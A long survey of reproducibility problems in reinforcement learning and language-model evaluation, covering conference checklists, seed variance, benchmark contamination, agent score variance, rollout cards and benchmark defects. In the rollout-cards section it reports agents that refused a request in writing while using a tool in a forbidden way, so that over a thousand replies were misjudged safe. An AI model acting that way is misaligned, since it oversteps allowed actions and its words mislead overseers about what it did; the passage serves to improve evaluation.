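Code release has improved most clearly. The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to 74% in 2019. At ICML, another large conference, it reached 67% in 2019 after the organisers said they would consider code when choosing papers. These figures cover all of machine learning, not just reinforcement learning. Sharing code was also already becoming more common, so it is unclear how much of the increase the policies caused.

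Statistical reporting was weaker. In the 2019 NeurIPS checklists, researchers marked error bars as "not applicable" for 36% of submissions, although for 89% they reported describing how they ran their experiments. At least a quarter of submissions must therefore have included experiments for which researchers considered error bars irrelevant.

When plots show a shaded band, its meaning varies. Huang and colleagues compared influential reinforcement-learning papers and found bands that showed a standard deviation, half a standard deviation, the full range or a 95% bootstrap interval. Several papers did not define the band or had none. For five runs with a standard deviation of 500 points, a band of half a standard deviation extends 250 points on each side of the average, while a 95% interval based on the t-distribution extends about 620.

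Evidence from recent years is less systematic. In 2025, RLC's organisers still described empirical practice in the field as "often substandard" and listed missing seed counts among the common errors, but this was an informed judgement rather than a count. The 2026 examples from robot safety and the control of physical systems used 5 to 20 runs, which compares well with the 3 to 10 that Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021. However, these examples come from different specialities and can't establish a trend.

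Checklist answers are self-reported. About 40% of the 2019 submissions were marked as including code at the time of review, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of them. Reviewers may have overlooked a link in some of the others. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 reviews. They had looked at it in 2,255 of those and found it useful in 1,315. Looking at code is much less work than running it once, which is itself less work than repeating the experiment.

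Pineau and colleagues do not report what share of the challenge papers were reproduced, because they found that most reports did not fit a single score. They cite a 2019 study in which Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. This gap suggests that many papers omit details their authors could supply, though authors who trust their results may also be more willing to help.

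JAIR uses separate badges to distinguish papers that share their materials from papers whose results have been reproduced. The "open data" and "open source" badges show the materials are public. "Reproducible research" means the editor, advised by reviewers, also found the rest of the checklist satisfactory. Only "independently reproduced" means another team has repeated the work and published a report. Anyone may submit such a report on any JAIR article, and the original authors get four weeks to respond. The journal can withdraw the badge if a later attempt to reproduce the work fails.

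Even that badge doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Gundersen and colleagues note that an unrepresentative data set will give the same wrong answer every time. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with the length of training. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that a ranking of algorithms trained on little data may not hold when they are trained on plenty, and that a line of research had drawn incorrect conclusions as a result. A paper could report a short Atari experiment perfectly and still mislead readers who want to train for longer.

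Pineau and colleagues acknowledge they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers, and in Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility*, Pineau called the checklist "just a tool". Reviewers gave higher scores to submissions with code, but this may be because careful teams are more likely both to write good papers and to release their code. Papers were also more likely to be accepted if their reviewers found the checklist useful, though only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them.

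### Cost, small laboratories and incentives

The most common objection is the amount of computing required. At three hours per run, the average in the Open RL Benchmark, the 440 runs in the second StepWise paragraph would take about 1,300 hours, while five runs of each method on each robot would take 60 hours. NeurIPS accepts this objection as a reason for leaving out error bars, but Patterson and colleagues do not. They argue that a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research, and that a team without the computing power for a proper Atari experiment should choose a smaller problem.

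Patterson and colleagues' rule is right for claims that one method is better than another, because a lack of money does not make weak evidence stronger. It is too strict for demonstrations. If a team can afford to train a very large system only once, the run still shows what the system can do, and Patterson and colleagues themselves accept such demonstrations. The NeurIPS exemption is therefore reasonable if researchers also limit their claim, a condition the checklist's example does not mention.

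A related worry is that expensive standards favour rich laboratories, as a requirement for 20 runs on every Atari game certainly would. RLC's approach reduces this problem because a small team can submit a modest claim tested on a small task, and reviewers cannot reject it for being too simple. Shared baseline runs also help. Large companies face a different difficulty because their code may contain trade secrets. In 2019, authors from industry often left code out of their first submission, but most reported providing it by the final version.

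Gundersen and colleagues respond to the complaint about the checklist's paperwork by noting that NeurIPS submissions rose by almost 40% in the year it became compulsory. This is weak evidence, because the whole field was growing. Submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, rose by 62% between 2018 and 2019.

Some researchers also object that shared code spreads mistakes. Anyone who reruns a program with a bug will get the same wrong result, and the suspected fault in the DDPG software could have affected every study that used it. Pineau and colleagues agree that writing a new implementation from the paper is valuable, but reply that errors are easier to find in code that people can read.

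Incentives are harder to change. Researchers gain most from new methods that beat old ones, and the StepWise team would probably find its first paragraph easier to publish than its second. Gundersen and colleagues add that keeping code private can give a team an advantage in follow-up work, and that researchers who check other people's results struggle to publish their findings. JAIR's editors expected reproducibility reports to attract few citations and considered putting them in a separate journal to protect JAIR's citation statistics, but decided to publish them in JAIR.

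NeurIPS has begun to give more credit for negative results and replications. NeurIPS (2026) lists "Negative Results" as a contribution type that authors can select. *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (NeurIPS, 2026) makes the former volunteer challenge an experimental official track of the December 2026 conference. The track accepts papers that confirm earlier claims as well as papers that fail to reproduce them, but only for claims published since 2025, so a new check of the 2018 SAC comparison would not qualify.

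## Do results from training language models with reinforcement learning reproduce?

The checklists and guides in the last section grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. Since 2024, many researchers have started training language models with reinforcement learning to make them better at mathematics, programming and computer use. They face the same problems as earlier researchers, along with new ones that come from how they test these models.

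In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a run starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict text, rather than from random weights. Researchers have often also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on worked examples. The model is the policy, and an episode is one complete answer to a question, written one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

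GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to each question, often eight, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

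Training runs take a lot of computing time. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, on 24 graphics processors for 46 hours. Twenty such runs would take about two and a half years on a single processor.

The score also depends on choices unrelated to training, such as the wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length and the program that finds the final answer in the text. It also depends on the temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most likely next token.

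### What one question is worth

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test for these models, has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that gets about 30% right, the standard error of a single attempt at the test is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or 8.4 points. A 95% interval extends about 16 points, or five questions, on each side of the score.

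That calculation treats the 30 questions as a sample of all the questions the examiners might have set. Repeated attempts at the same 30 vary less, because the model almost always solves some questions and almost never solves others. If pᵢ is the chance of solving question i, and there are N questions, the variance between attempts is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that the score of the widely used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between attempts. Averaging ten attempts reduces this to 1.5 points, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 questions, which is nearly 7 points. Some of that uncertainty cancels when two models answer the same questions, so a comparison on this test can be fairly precise even though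 it is weak evidence about mathematical ability in general.

The same team tested nine open models with 20 seeds each. The seeds set the random draws a trained model makes while writing its answers, so the team did not retrain the models. A single model's score still varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40 questions. The team recommends at least ten attempts on tests this small.

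Test settings mattered about as much. Changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points, and a low limit on answer length cut off some answers before the model had finished. When the team ran the same model on five computing clusters, its AIME score varied by up to 8 points between clusters. Chance explains part of that gap, since five averages of ten attempts each would typically span about 4 points even on identical machines.

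### Which gains survived a second test?

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models, all on the same hardware and software. They gave each model suitable prompts and its own best sampling settings, and averaged its scores over ten attempts on the small tests and three on the larger ones. The table shows how many percentage points some of the models trained with reinforcement learning scored above their starting models. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

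| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| II-Thought | R1-Distill-1.5B | +3.3 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
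| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models on several tests disappeared. R1-Distill had already learned from the written reasoning of a much larger model, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. Gains over Alibaba's Qwen models were often large.

The team concluded that only DeepScaleR clearly improved on R1-Distill across the tests, but in their own results FastCuRL's average gain over all six tests was 4.5 points, nearly the same as DeepScaleR's 4.6. FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2025 was also more than twice its standard error.

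The comparison tests one trained model per method. The ten attempts measure how much that model's answers vary, but not how much results would differ between training runs. So although the retest shows that the released Open-RS models are no better than their starting point, another run of the same method might do better or worse.

Models fine-tuned on worked solutions from larger models improved more consistently, and Hochlehnert and colleagues call that approach more mature. But learning from a stronger model is an advantage that a system trained only on whether its answers are right or wrong does not have. The study also covers only small open models from early 2025, so it does not establish how well reinforcement learning works in the much larger systems companies have trained since.

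### Weak baselines, familiar questions and random rewards

A gain can look large because the baseline is weak. On MATH500, Oat-Zero scored 79.4, a gain of 15 points over its starting model, which scored 64.3. But Alibaba had also released a version of the starting model fine-tuned to follow instructions, which scored 82.9. A paper that used this version as the baseline would report a loss of 3.5 points. On AIME 2024, however, Oat-Zero beat the tuned version by 12 points.

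The test can also put the baseline at a disadvantage. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. One of their starting models scored 20.8 when they limited its answers to 1,536 tokens and 77.2 when they allowed 4,096. Under the shorter limit, it ran out of tokens on 670 of 1,000 questions. Their fine-tuned models wrote much shorter answers, so under that limit, training would have appeared to produce a huge gain in ability.

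Their first scoring program had a similar fault. The prompt asked for the answer on a line of its own, but the program took whichever option the model mentioned last. A model that gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong could lose the point. On one test, this error favoured the fine-tuned model by 29.8 points.

Contamination is another source of false gains. If test questions are in the training data, a model can score well by remembering them. LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on the 2024 AIME and nothing on the 2025 one, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the older test. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the models had seen the questions or their developers had kept adjusting the method until it did well on them.

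Kirouane and Petrocheilos found direct evidence of contamination in their own work. Of 450 logic questions, 175 shared a run of 13 words or symbols with the training data. When they removed those questions, some models' scores barely changed and others changed by 22 points. Contamination can therefore change which model appears better, as well as raise scores overall. This kind of search misses reworded questions.

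Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that earlier work had shown Qwen models could get most of the benefit of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) from random rewards. A model can't learn which answers are right from a random reward, so if its score rises anyway, training has probably brought out something it could already do. A similar gain with real rewards is then no evidence that the model learned anything from them.

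Later researchers can apply this finding by using random rewards as a control. Before their reinforcement-learning experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos wrote that they would withdraw any claimed improvement that a run with random rewards matched. They started four runs from the same fine-tuned model, three with real rewards and one with random rewards. The starting model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 24.1% of questions. After training with real rewards, the figure was between 2.5% and 5.6%, compared with 22.1% after training with random rewards.

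Accuracy rose from 73.7 to about 77 with real rewards and to 74.0 with random ones. Kirouane and Petrocheilos made no claim about that difference, because they had already found that changing a seed could move their scores by more than that. Each kind of reward had only one run, but the three runs with real rewards gave similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Random rewards had helped in the earlier work but didn't here, perhaps because this model had already been fine-tuned.

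### How much do training runs vary?

They discovered this late, after spending several weeks improving their training data and building five new versions of it. When they trained one configuration with three seeds, changing only the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights being trained, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every effect they had been interpreting was smaller than this 7.7-point range, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

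Careful data selection was one of the ideas that failed. Training on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning gave a score of 69.5, and training on the same number of random examples gave 69.0. One effect seemed to hold up because it was based on 15 runs. Models trained only on examples with reasoning averaged 73.6, while those then trained on ordinary conversation as well averaged 66.7. But this effect is uncertain too, because the runs also used different versions of the data, and the difference was no longer significant in a test that accounted for this (p = 0.125).

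Raoof and colleagues found much less variation. They compared three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs that each started from the same fine-tuned model and trained it to solve programming tasks. The runs' average scores differed by at most 1.6 points on one group of benchmarks and 2.0 points on another. They concluded that their training is reproducible to within about 2 points.

The two results differ for several reasons. The Greek runs used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and each began with different random values in the weights it trained. Raoof and colleagues' runs began from one shared model and trained for at most 48 steps. Their runs also differed from one another in the learning rate and in the step at which the team saved the model, so they do not measure the effect of the seed alone.

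Averaging also hides some of the variation. Two of Raoof and colleagues' three runs scored 13.5 and 8.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, although their averages over three benchmarks were only half a point apart. In the Greek study, most of the range came from the logic questions, where the possible answers are "true", "false" and "unknown". Changing the seed for one model cut the share of true statements it recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. True statements account for a third of the logic score, and logic is a third of the total, so this change alone can lower the total by about 7.5 points.

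The Greek result therefore looks like an occasional failure of the kind that DQN and PPO showed on small control tasks, and three runs can easily miss such a failure. Three runs also give a very poor estimate of the spread. The 95% interval for the Greek study's standard deviation, 4.4 points, is 2.3 to 27.7. For Raoof and colleagues' larger standard deviation, 1.0 points, the interval is 0.5 to 6.3. The intervals overlap, so the studies may not disagree.

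A spread of 2 points is still large enough to affect some comparisons. Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of training tasks, with one run for each, and the scores ranged from 14.1 to 21.7. The best source was 4.3 points ahead of the next, and even the weakest of its three runs would have come first. The other seven sources were within 3.3 points of each other. With a standard deviation of about 1 point between runs, seven equally good sources would typically span nearly 3 points, so the order of these seven is weak evidence of which are better.

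### The same agent, tested ten times

In this field, an agent is a language model together with a program that lets it use tools, such as a command line. An agent takes many steps during a test, and each step depends on the ones before. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary without any retraining. They ran every combination of three models, two tool programs and two temperature settings ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

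The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was usually about 1.5 points, much less than on AIME because this benchmark has far more questions. Many papers test an agent once and report improvements of 2 or 3 points, which is within this range.

Scores varied about as much as before when the temperature was set to 0. At that setting a model always picks the most likely token, but rounding differences on the processor can change which token that is. The setting also lowered scores in some cases. With one of the tool programs, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

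Once two attempts differ by a token, everything the model writes afterwards can differ too. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first attempt and "Let me check" in the second. In the first attempt, the model looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

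An average score also doesn't show how dependable an agent is. With its other tool program, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on a typical attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure matters to a programmer who can check the work and try again, and the 15.5% figure to someone who needs the agent to work unattended.

By the usual power calculation, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes nine test runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures are for comparing finished agents. To compare training methods, a team has to allow for variation between training runs as well. If it does k training runs and tests each resulting model m times, the variance of the average score is

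$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{k\,m}$$

σ_T is the standard deviation between training runs, and σ_E is the standard deviation between tests of one model. Suppose σ_E is 1.5 points and the team trains only once. If σ_T is 4.4, as in the Greek study, testing the model ten times instead of once reduces the standard error only from 4.6 to 4.4. If σ_T is 1.0, the extra tests reduce it from 1.8 to 1.1. Extra tests take much less compute than extra training, but they help much only when results vary little between training runs.

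### Which questions are too hard?

Randomness also affects the choice of training questions. Since a model learns nothing from questions it always or never solves, many methods estimate each question's difficulty from a few attempts and then drop, repeat or reweight the question. Researchers have also used such estimates to study the limits of RLVR. In 2026, Chen and colleagues described "unlearnable" questions, which a model sometimes solves but hardly improves on.

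Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated that work with a small Qwen model and 1,023 mathematics questions. The model improved on the supposedly unlearnable questions at about a third of the rate for learnable ones. The slow learning was therefore real, but the list of questions classed as unlearnable was unstable.

To make the list, the team began with 292 questions that the model solved no more than 10% of the time. The original method then removes any question that earned no reward during training, since a model can't be expected to learn from those. The length of the list depended on how the team applied this rule across five training runs. The list had 74 questions when they removed every question that earned no reward in at least one run, and 228 when they removed only those that earned no reward in any of the five. Lists made from single runs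 had 145 to 150 questions.

The original rule gets worse with more runs, because each added run is another chance for the model to fail every attempt at a hard question. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row. Chakma and colleagues gave the model 128 attempts at each of the 218 questions the rule removed, and it solved 116 of them at least once.

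The team also tested how well such lists repeat, measuring agreement as the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Lists from different training runs had an agreement of 0.75, while two lists from the same model, with only the sampled answers changed, had 0.80. Most of the disagreement therefore came from sampling too few answers, not from differences between training runs. With 8 to 16 answers per question, a typical number, agreement was between 0.63 and 0.73. The team projects that reaching 0.90 would take 242 answers per question, or about 250,000 in total for this small set.

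### Rollout cards

Two teams with identical records of what an agent did can publish different scores. Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks, solves 40, fails 50 and crashes on the other 10. Its score is 40% if the team counts the crashes as failures and 44% if the team leaves them out. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which rule the team used.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular software projects for training and testing agents. None reported the main score together with the number of attempts that had failed to run or been skipped. Most dropped such attempts without a visible count, some treated them as wrong answers, and a few recorded them elsewhere.

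The team also listed 37 cases in which two programs gave different success rates, costs or times for what should have been the same thing. For example, the language model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on a general-knowledge test with one program and 48.8 with another. Some of these cases involve more than reporting. Here, the two programs worded their prompts differently, so the model may have given different answers.

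A second experiment avoids that problem. Masters and colleagues took published outputs, left them unchanged and applied different scoring rules to them.

| Benchmark | What the rule changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Software that runs the tests | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | How to find the answer in the text | 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Exact matching or a language model as judge | 4.2 points |
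| τ-bench (customer service with tools) | Check the final database or the agent's actions | 16.9 points |
| MLE-bench (data-science contests) | What counts as a pass | 20.9 points |

The largest effect is on MLE-bench, where 34.2% of the entries beat the median human competitor and 13.3% would have won a gold medal. It is also the easiest to explain, because the two figures measure different things, and a paper that states its definition does not mislead readers. The τ-bench result is more worrying because both rules are meant to measure whether the agent did its job, yet switching between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time.

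Missing answers had a smaller effect. Two systems built on the same version of GPT-4o were 15.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. One had submitted no answer for 50 of the 500 problems, and the other had submitted no answer for four. Not counting the missing answers reduced the gap to 13.3 points.

A rollout card is a package that researchers would publish along with a score. It contains:

- the record of every attempt, including the task, the agent's messages and actions, the results its tools returned, the timing, and any crash or cancellation
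- the reporting rules behind each published score, with the code or version used
- a "drops manifest", which lists what each rule ignored or filtered out
- a note of anything the researchers withheld, and why

With such a card, a reader could apply another rule to the same attempts or ask a question the original team had not considered. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed attempts from a published safety test that had judged agents by their written replies. Of 4,855 replies marked safe, 1,002 came from attempts in which the agent had also used a tool in a forbidden way. In almost all of those, the agent had refused the request in writing.

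Even with the cards, a team can choose the rule that makes its results look best, or publish a card only for its best training run.

Most of the burden would fall on the researchers who publish, while their readers and competitors would get most of the benefit. Storage is a small part of that burden. The 60,000 attempts in the SWE-bench experiment came to about 26 billion tokens, or roughly 100 gigabytes of plain text, which fits on an ordinary disk. Converting the records and checking them for private or licensed material takes more work. Masters and colleagues have released software that does some of the conversion, but each new kind of record still needs its own adapter.

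Publishing full records could also contaminate later tests, because the records contain the tasks and successful solutions, and future models may train on them. Companies may have commercial reasons to keep their agents' reasoning private. Researchers using the format can restrict access or remove parts of the record, but outsiders can then recheck only the scores computed from what remains.

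## Does a benchmark represent the problem it stands for?

Few people need a program that plays Breakout or a simulated leg that hops. Researchers use such tasks as stand-ins, which Nguyen calls "epistemic proxies", and expect a method that does better on the benchmark to do better on other problems of the same kind. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) turns this expectation into a partly testable requirement that an algorithm that performs well on a benchmark should also perform well on other tasks with similar objectives.

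More runs and fuller records make a score more reliable, but they don't show whether it carries over to another task. That question matters to someone using a benchmark table to choose an algorithm for a robot the benchmark doesn't include. An engineer can ignore it if they only need a policy for one robot and have an accurate simulator of it.

### Overfitting to the test

In Mountain Car, a classic small task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Researchers have long known the best policy. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) points out that a program that followed this policy from the first step, without learning anything, would beat every program that learns.

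Evaluation overfitting occurs when an algorithm does well in an evaluation but not across the target distribution, which is the range of conditions the researchers care about. In supervised learning, this usually means that a model fits its training examples but fails on new ones, and researchers guard against it by holding some data back. This is rarely the problem in reinforcement learning, because a simulator can always supply fresh data. But researchers can also use the simulator to try any number of learning rates and network designs on the same task, and they learn more about the task with each attempt. As a result, the algorithm itself can become specialised to that task, even if nobody intends it.

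Researchers have to say what a method is meant to do before anyone can tell whether it has overfitted. If a program is meant to hover a helicopter in any wind, and learns to do so, it suits its purpose even if it can do nothing else, but it is overfitted if it can hover only in the wind speed its designers used for testing.

Whiteson and colleagues propose drawing a new version of the task from a stated distribution for every trial. To demonstrate this, they varied Mountain Car and two other small tasks, mainly by adding noise and transforming the numbers the agent observes. They compared three versions of an algorithm that divides the range of each observation into cells. One knew the correct range for each variation, one used a single range wide enough for all of them, and one adjusted the range as it learned. They chose settings on 25 sampled variations and tested on 100 new ones. The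 adaptive version did about as well as the one that knew the ranges, and much better than the one with a single wide range.

On one fixed task, the adaptive version would have shown no advantage, because a researcher could look up the range and type it in. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the variations to favour adaptation, so the experiment supports their way of testing rather than the algorithm.

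Researchers who know the distribution can still overfit to it. A third party could keep it secret, but this is practical mainly in competitions, because elsewhere it would have to stay secret for as long as anyone wanted to compare new methods with old ones.

### Memorised games and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, each game started in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick movements always had the same result. A program could score well by memorising a good sequence, without using the screen.

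In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm they call the Brute. It records every action sequence it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

DQN's designers had tried to discourage memorisation by making the agent do nothing for up to 30 steps at the start of each episode. The game is still predictable after that, however, and methods like the Brute still do well. Machado and colleagues instead proposed sticky actions, which add randomness throughout the episode. If the agent chooses action a_t on a frame, the emulator executes

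$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where A_{t−1} is the action it executed on the previous frame. At the recommended setting, ς = 0.25, a new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, and the average delay is a third of a frame. An agent that reacts to the screen can correct for such small delays. A memorised sequence can't, because each delay may leave the game in a state that the sequence doesn't fit.

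Machado and colleagues tested both kinds of program on five games, with 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, predictable | Brute, sticky | DQN, predictable | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

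The Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders only when the games were predictable. Across all 60 games, sticky actions lowered DQN's scores in only three. One of these was Breakout, where Nagarajan and colleagues had also seen DQN's average score fall when they let the environment vary.

Sticky actions stop an agent from memorising a sequence of actions, but researchers can still tune a method to the 60 games. Machado and colleagues therefore advise choosing settings on a few training games and reporting results on the others. Castro notes that this practice has become less common.

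### Two robots called Hopper

The Hopper described so far belongs to OpenAI Gym and its successor, Gymnasium. The DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots, has its own Hopper. It is also a one-legged robot that should hop forward, and it runs on the same physics engine.

The DeepMind version differs in three main ways. The robot has an extra joint in its torso, so the policy controls four torques instead of three. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. A fall doesn't end the episode, so a robot that stays down earns nothing for the rest of the 1,000 steps.

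Voelcker and colleagues tested algorithms whose inventors had all published results on the Gym version of Hopper. Three of them, SAC, MBPO and ALM, learn from the task's reward, and of these only MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts the effects of actions. The team trained them with 30 seeds on the Gym Hopper, the DeepMind Hopper, and a modified Gym Hopper whose episodes continued after a fall.

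On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, they earned no reward, while SAC struggled but learned something. A paper could therefore recommend learning a model or advise against it, depending on which version it used. The rule about falls doesn't explain most of the difference, since SAC and ALM scored about the same on the modified Gym robot, though MBPO did worse.

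The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, does not use the task's reward. It is trained to produce behaviours that a second network can tell apart. The original DIAYN paper reported a variety of dynamic movements on the Gym version. On the DeepMind version, the robot mostly moved into one of several contorted poses and stayed there. Still poses are easy to tell apart, and with no penalty for falling, the training gave DIAYN no incentive to produce anything more dynamic. The original finding therefore depended partly on Gym's rule of ending an episode after a fall.

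The robots have different bodies and rewards, so one could expect different results. Voelcker and colleagues reply that an algorithm meant for robots in general should not be so sensitive to such differences. One limit of their experiment is that they used the settings from the original papers or code, which suited the Gym robot, although they report that moderate tuning didn't fix MBPO or ALM. Another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind Hopper, so the failure isn't common to all algorithms that learn a model.

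The results show that a label such as "legged robot" is a poor guide to which tasks will give similar results. Voelcker and colleagues want researchers to group tasks by measurable properties, such as how hard it is to discover rewarding actions.

### What problem does an Atari program solve?

Software options can change the task even within a single benchmark. Papers usually describe algorithms using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that specifies the states, the actions, the reward, how an episode starts, and how each action changes the state. Castro argues that researchers seldom say how their software corresponds to this model, and uses Atari to show why they should.

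The console produces 60 frames a second, but the usual software repeats each action for four frames, which is called frame skipping. The agent therefore chooses 15 actions a second, which makes learning easier but prevents faster reactions.

**Frame stacking.** A single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so the software gives the network the last four images it has processed. With frame skipping, these cover about a quarter of a second of play. In Castro's tests on five games, changing either the stacking or the skipping had a large effect on DQN's scores. In a Markov decision process, the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future, so if older images improve the score, the recent ones were not a complete state. Castro therefore regards Atari as partially observable, meaning the agent has to infer some of the state.

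Reward clipping replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1, so that the same learning rate works for all games. Suppose a player has time to shoot either ten small ships worth 10 points each or one large ship worth 200 (these numbers are invented). The large ship is the better choice, at 200 points against 100. After clipping, the small ships are worth 10 in total and the large one is worth 1, so the agent learns to shoot the small ones. The paper then reports the agent's score in the game's original points.

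**Lost lives.** Popular libraries have opposite defaults for whether a lost life ends a training episode, so two teams that train DQN with default settings can be solving different problems without knowing it. If a lost life ends the episode, the agent learns to expect no reward afterward, as if the game were over. This may teach it to avoid danger, but it can't learn when a life is worth sacrificing for points. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) also considers it unfair to compare agents that receive the lost-life signal with agents that don't.

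Agents that train with different discount factors also pursue different objectives, and the undiscounted score in a paper usually matches none of them.

Castro makes six recommendations:

1. State how the software corresponds to the mathematical model.
2. Report the discount factors for training and evaluation, and use the same evaluation discount for every method in a comparison.
3. State how long the experiment lasts and how that length suits the research question.
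4. Name the tasks used for tuning and those used for evaluation, preferably with no overlap, and compare methods only on the second set.
5. Rely less on averages over many games and more on analysis of each game.
6. Prefer benchmarks that researchers understand well, that are diverse and easy to extend, and that nobody designed with particular algorithms in mind.

Most of the first three require only a few extra lines in a paper. The fifth is harder to follow because, as Agarwal and colleagues found, a reliable result for a single game takes more runs per game than a reliable average over many games. Castro's own experiments used five runs per game, which is enough to suggest where a method helps, but confirming a smaller effect on any one game would take a larger experiment.

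### When the code differs from the description

Frame skipping and reward clipping work as their programmers intended, but a benchmark can also contain mistakes that change the task without anyone noticing. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which a program assigns electric cars to charging stations in simulated traffic in Rabat and Tangier. They found five defects. None stopped the simulation, and the final results tables looked plausible.

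| Defect | What went wrong | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shared random numbers | Station failures and the agent's own choices used the same random stream, so runs with the same seed had different failures | Failure records differed in all 42 pairs of runs that should have matched |
| Misplaced clipping | A limit on the reward, meant for one experimental condition, also applied to the condition without it | Not measured |
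| Double scaling | The code scaled a driving distance twice | The reward term for detours had at most 1/10,000 of its intended size |
| Repeated counting | The code counted a rejected car again every second | An average of 9,402 rejections per episode, with only 75 cars |
| Missing inputs | The documentation listed 17 inputs, but the network received 13 | Networks with 13 and 17 inputs chose different actions in 16.6% of situations for DQN and 16.3% for a variant, Double DQN |

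The rejection count was at least 125 times too high in that example, which comes from DQN in Rabat's evening traffic. Average counts for the benchmark's four non-random programs were 94 to 103 times too high in Rabat and 9 to 12.5 times too high in Tangier. The error also affected training, because each repeated rejection added another penalty to the experience the agent learned from.

Double scaling made the comparison unfair in a different way. For the two neural-network programs, it nearly removed the detour term from the reward for a completed charge. A simpler program that stored its estimates in a table still received the full term, so the programs were training on different objectives.

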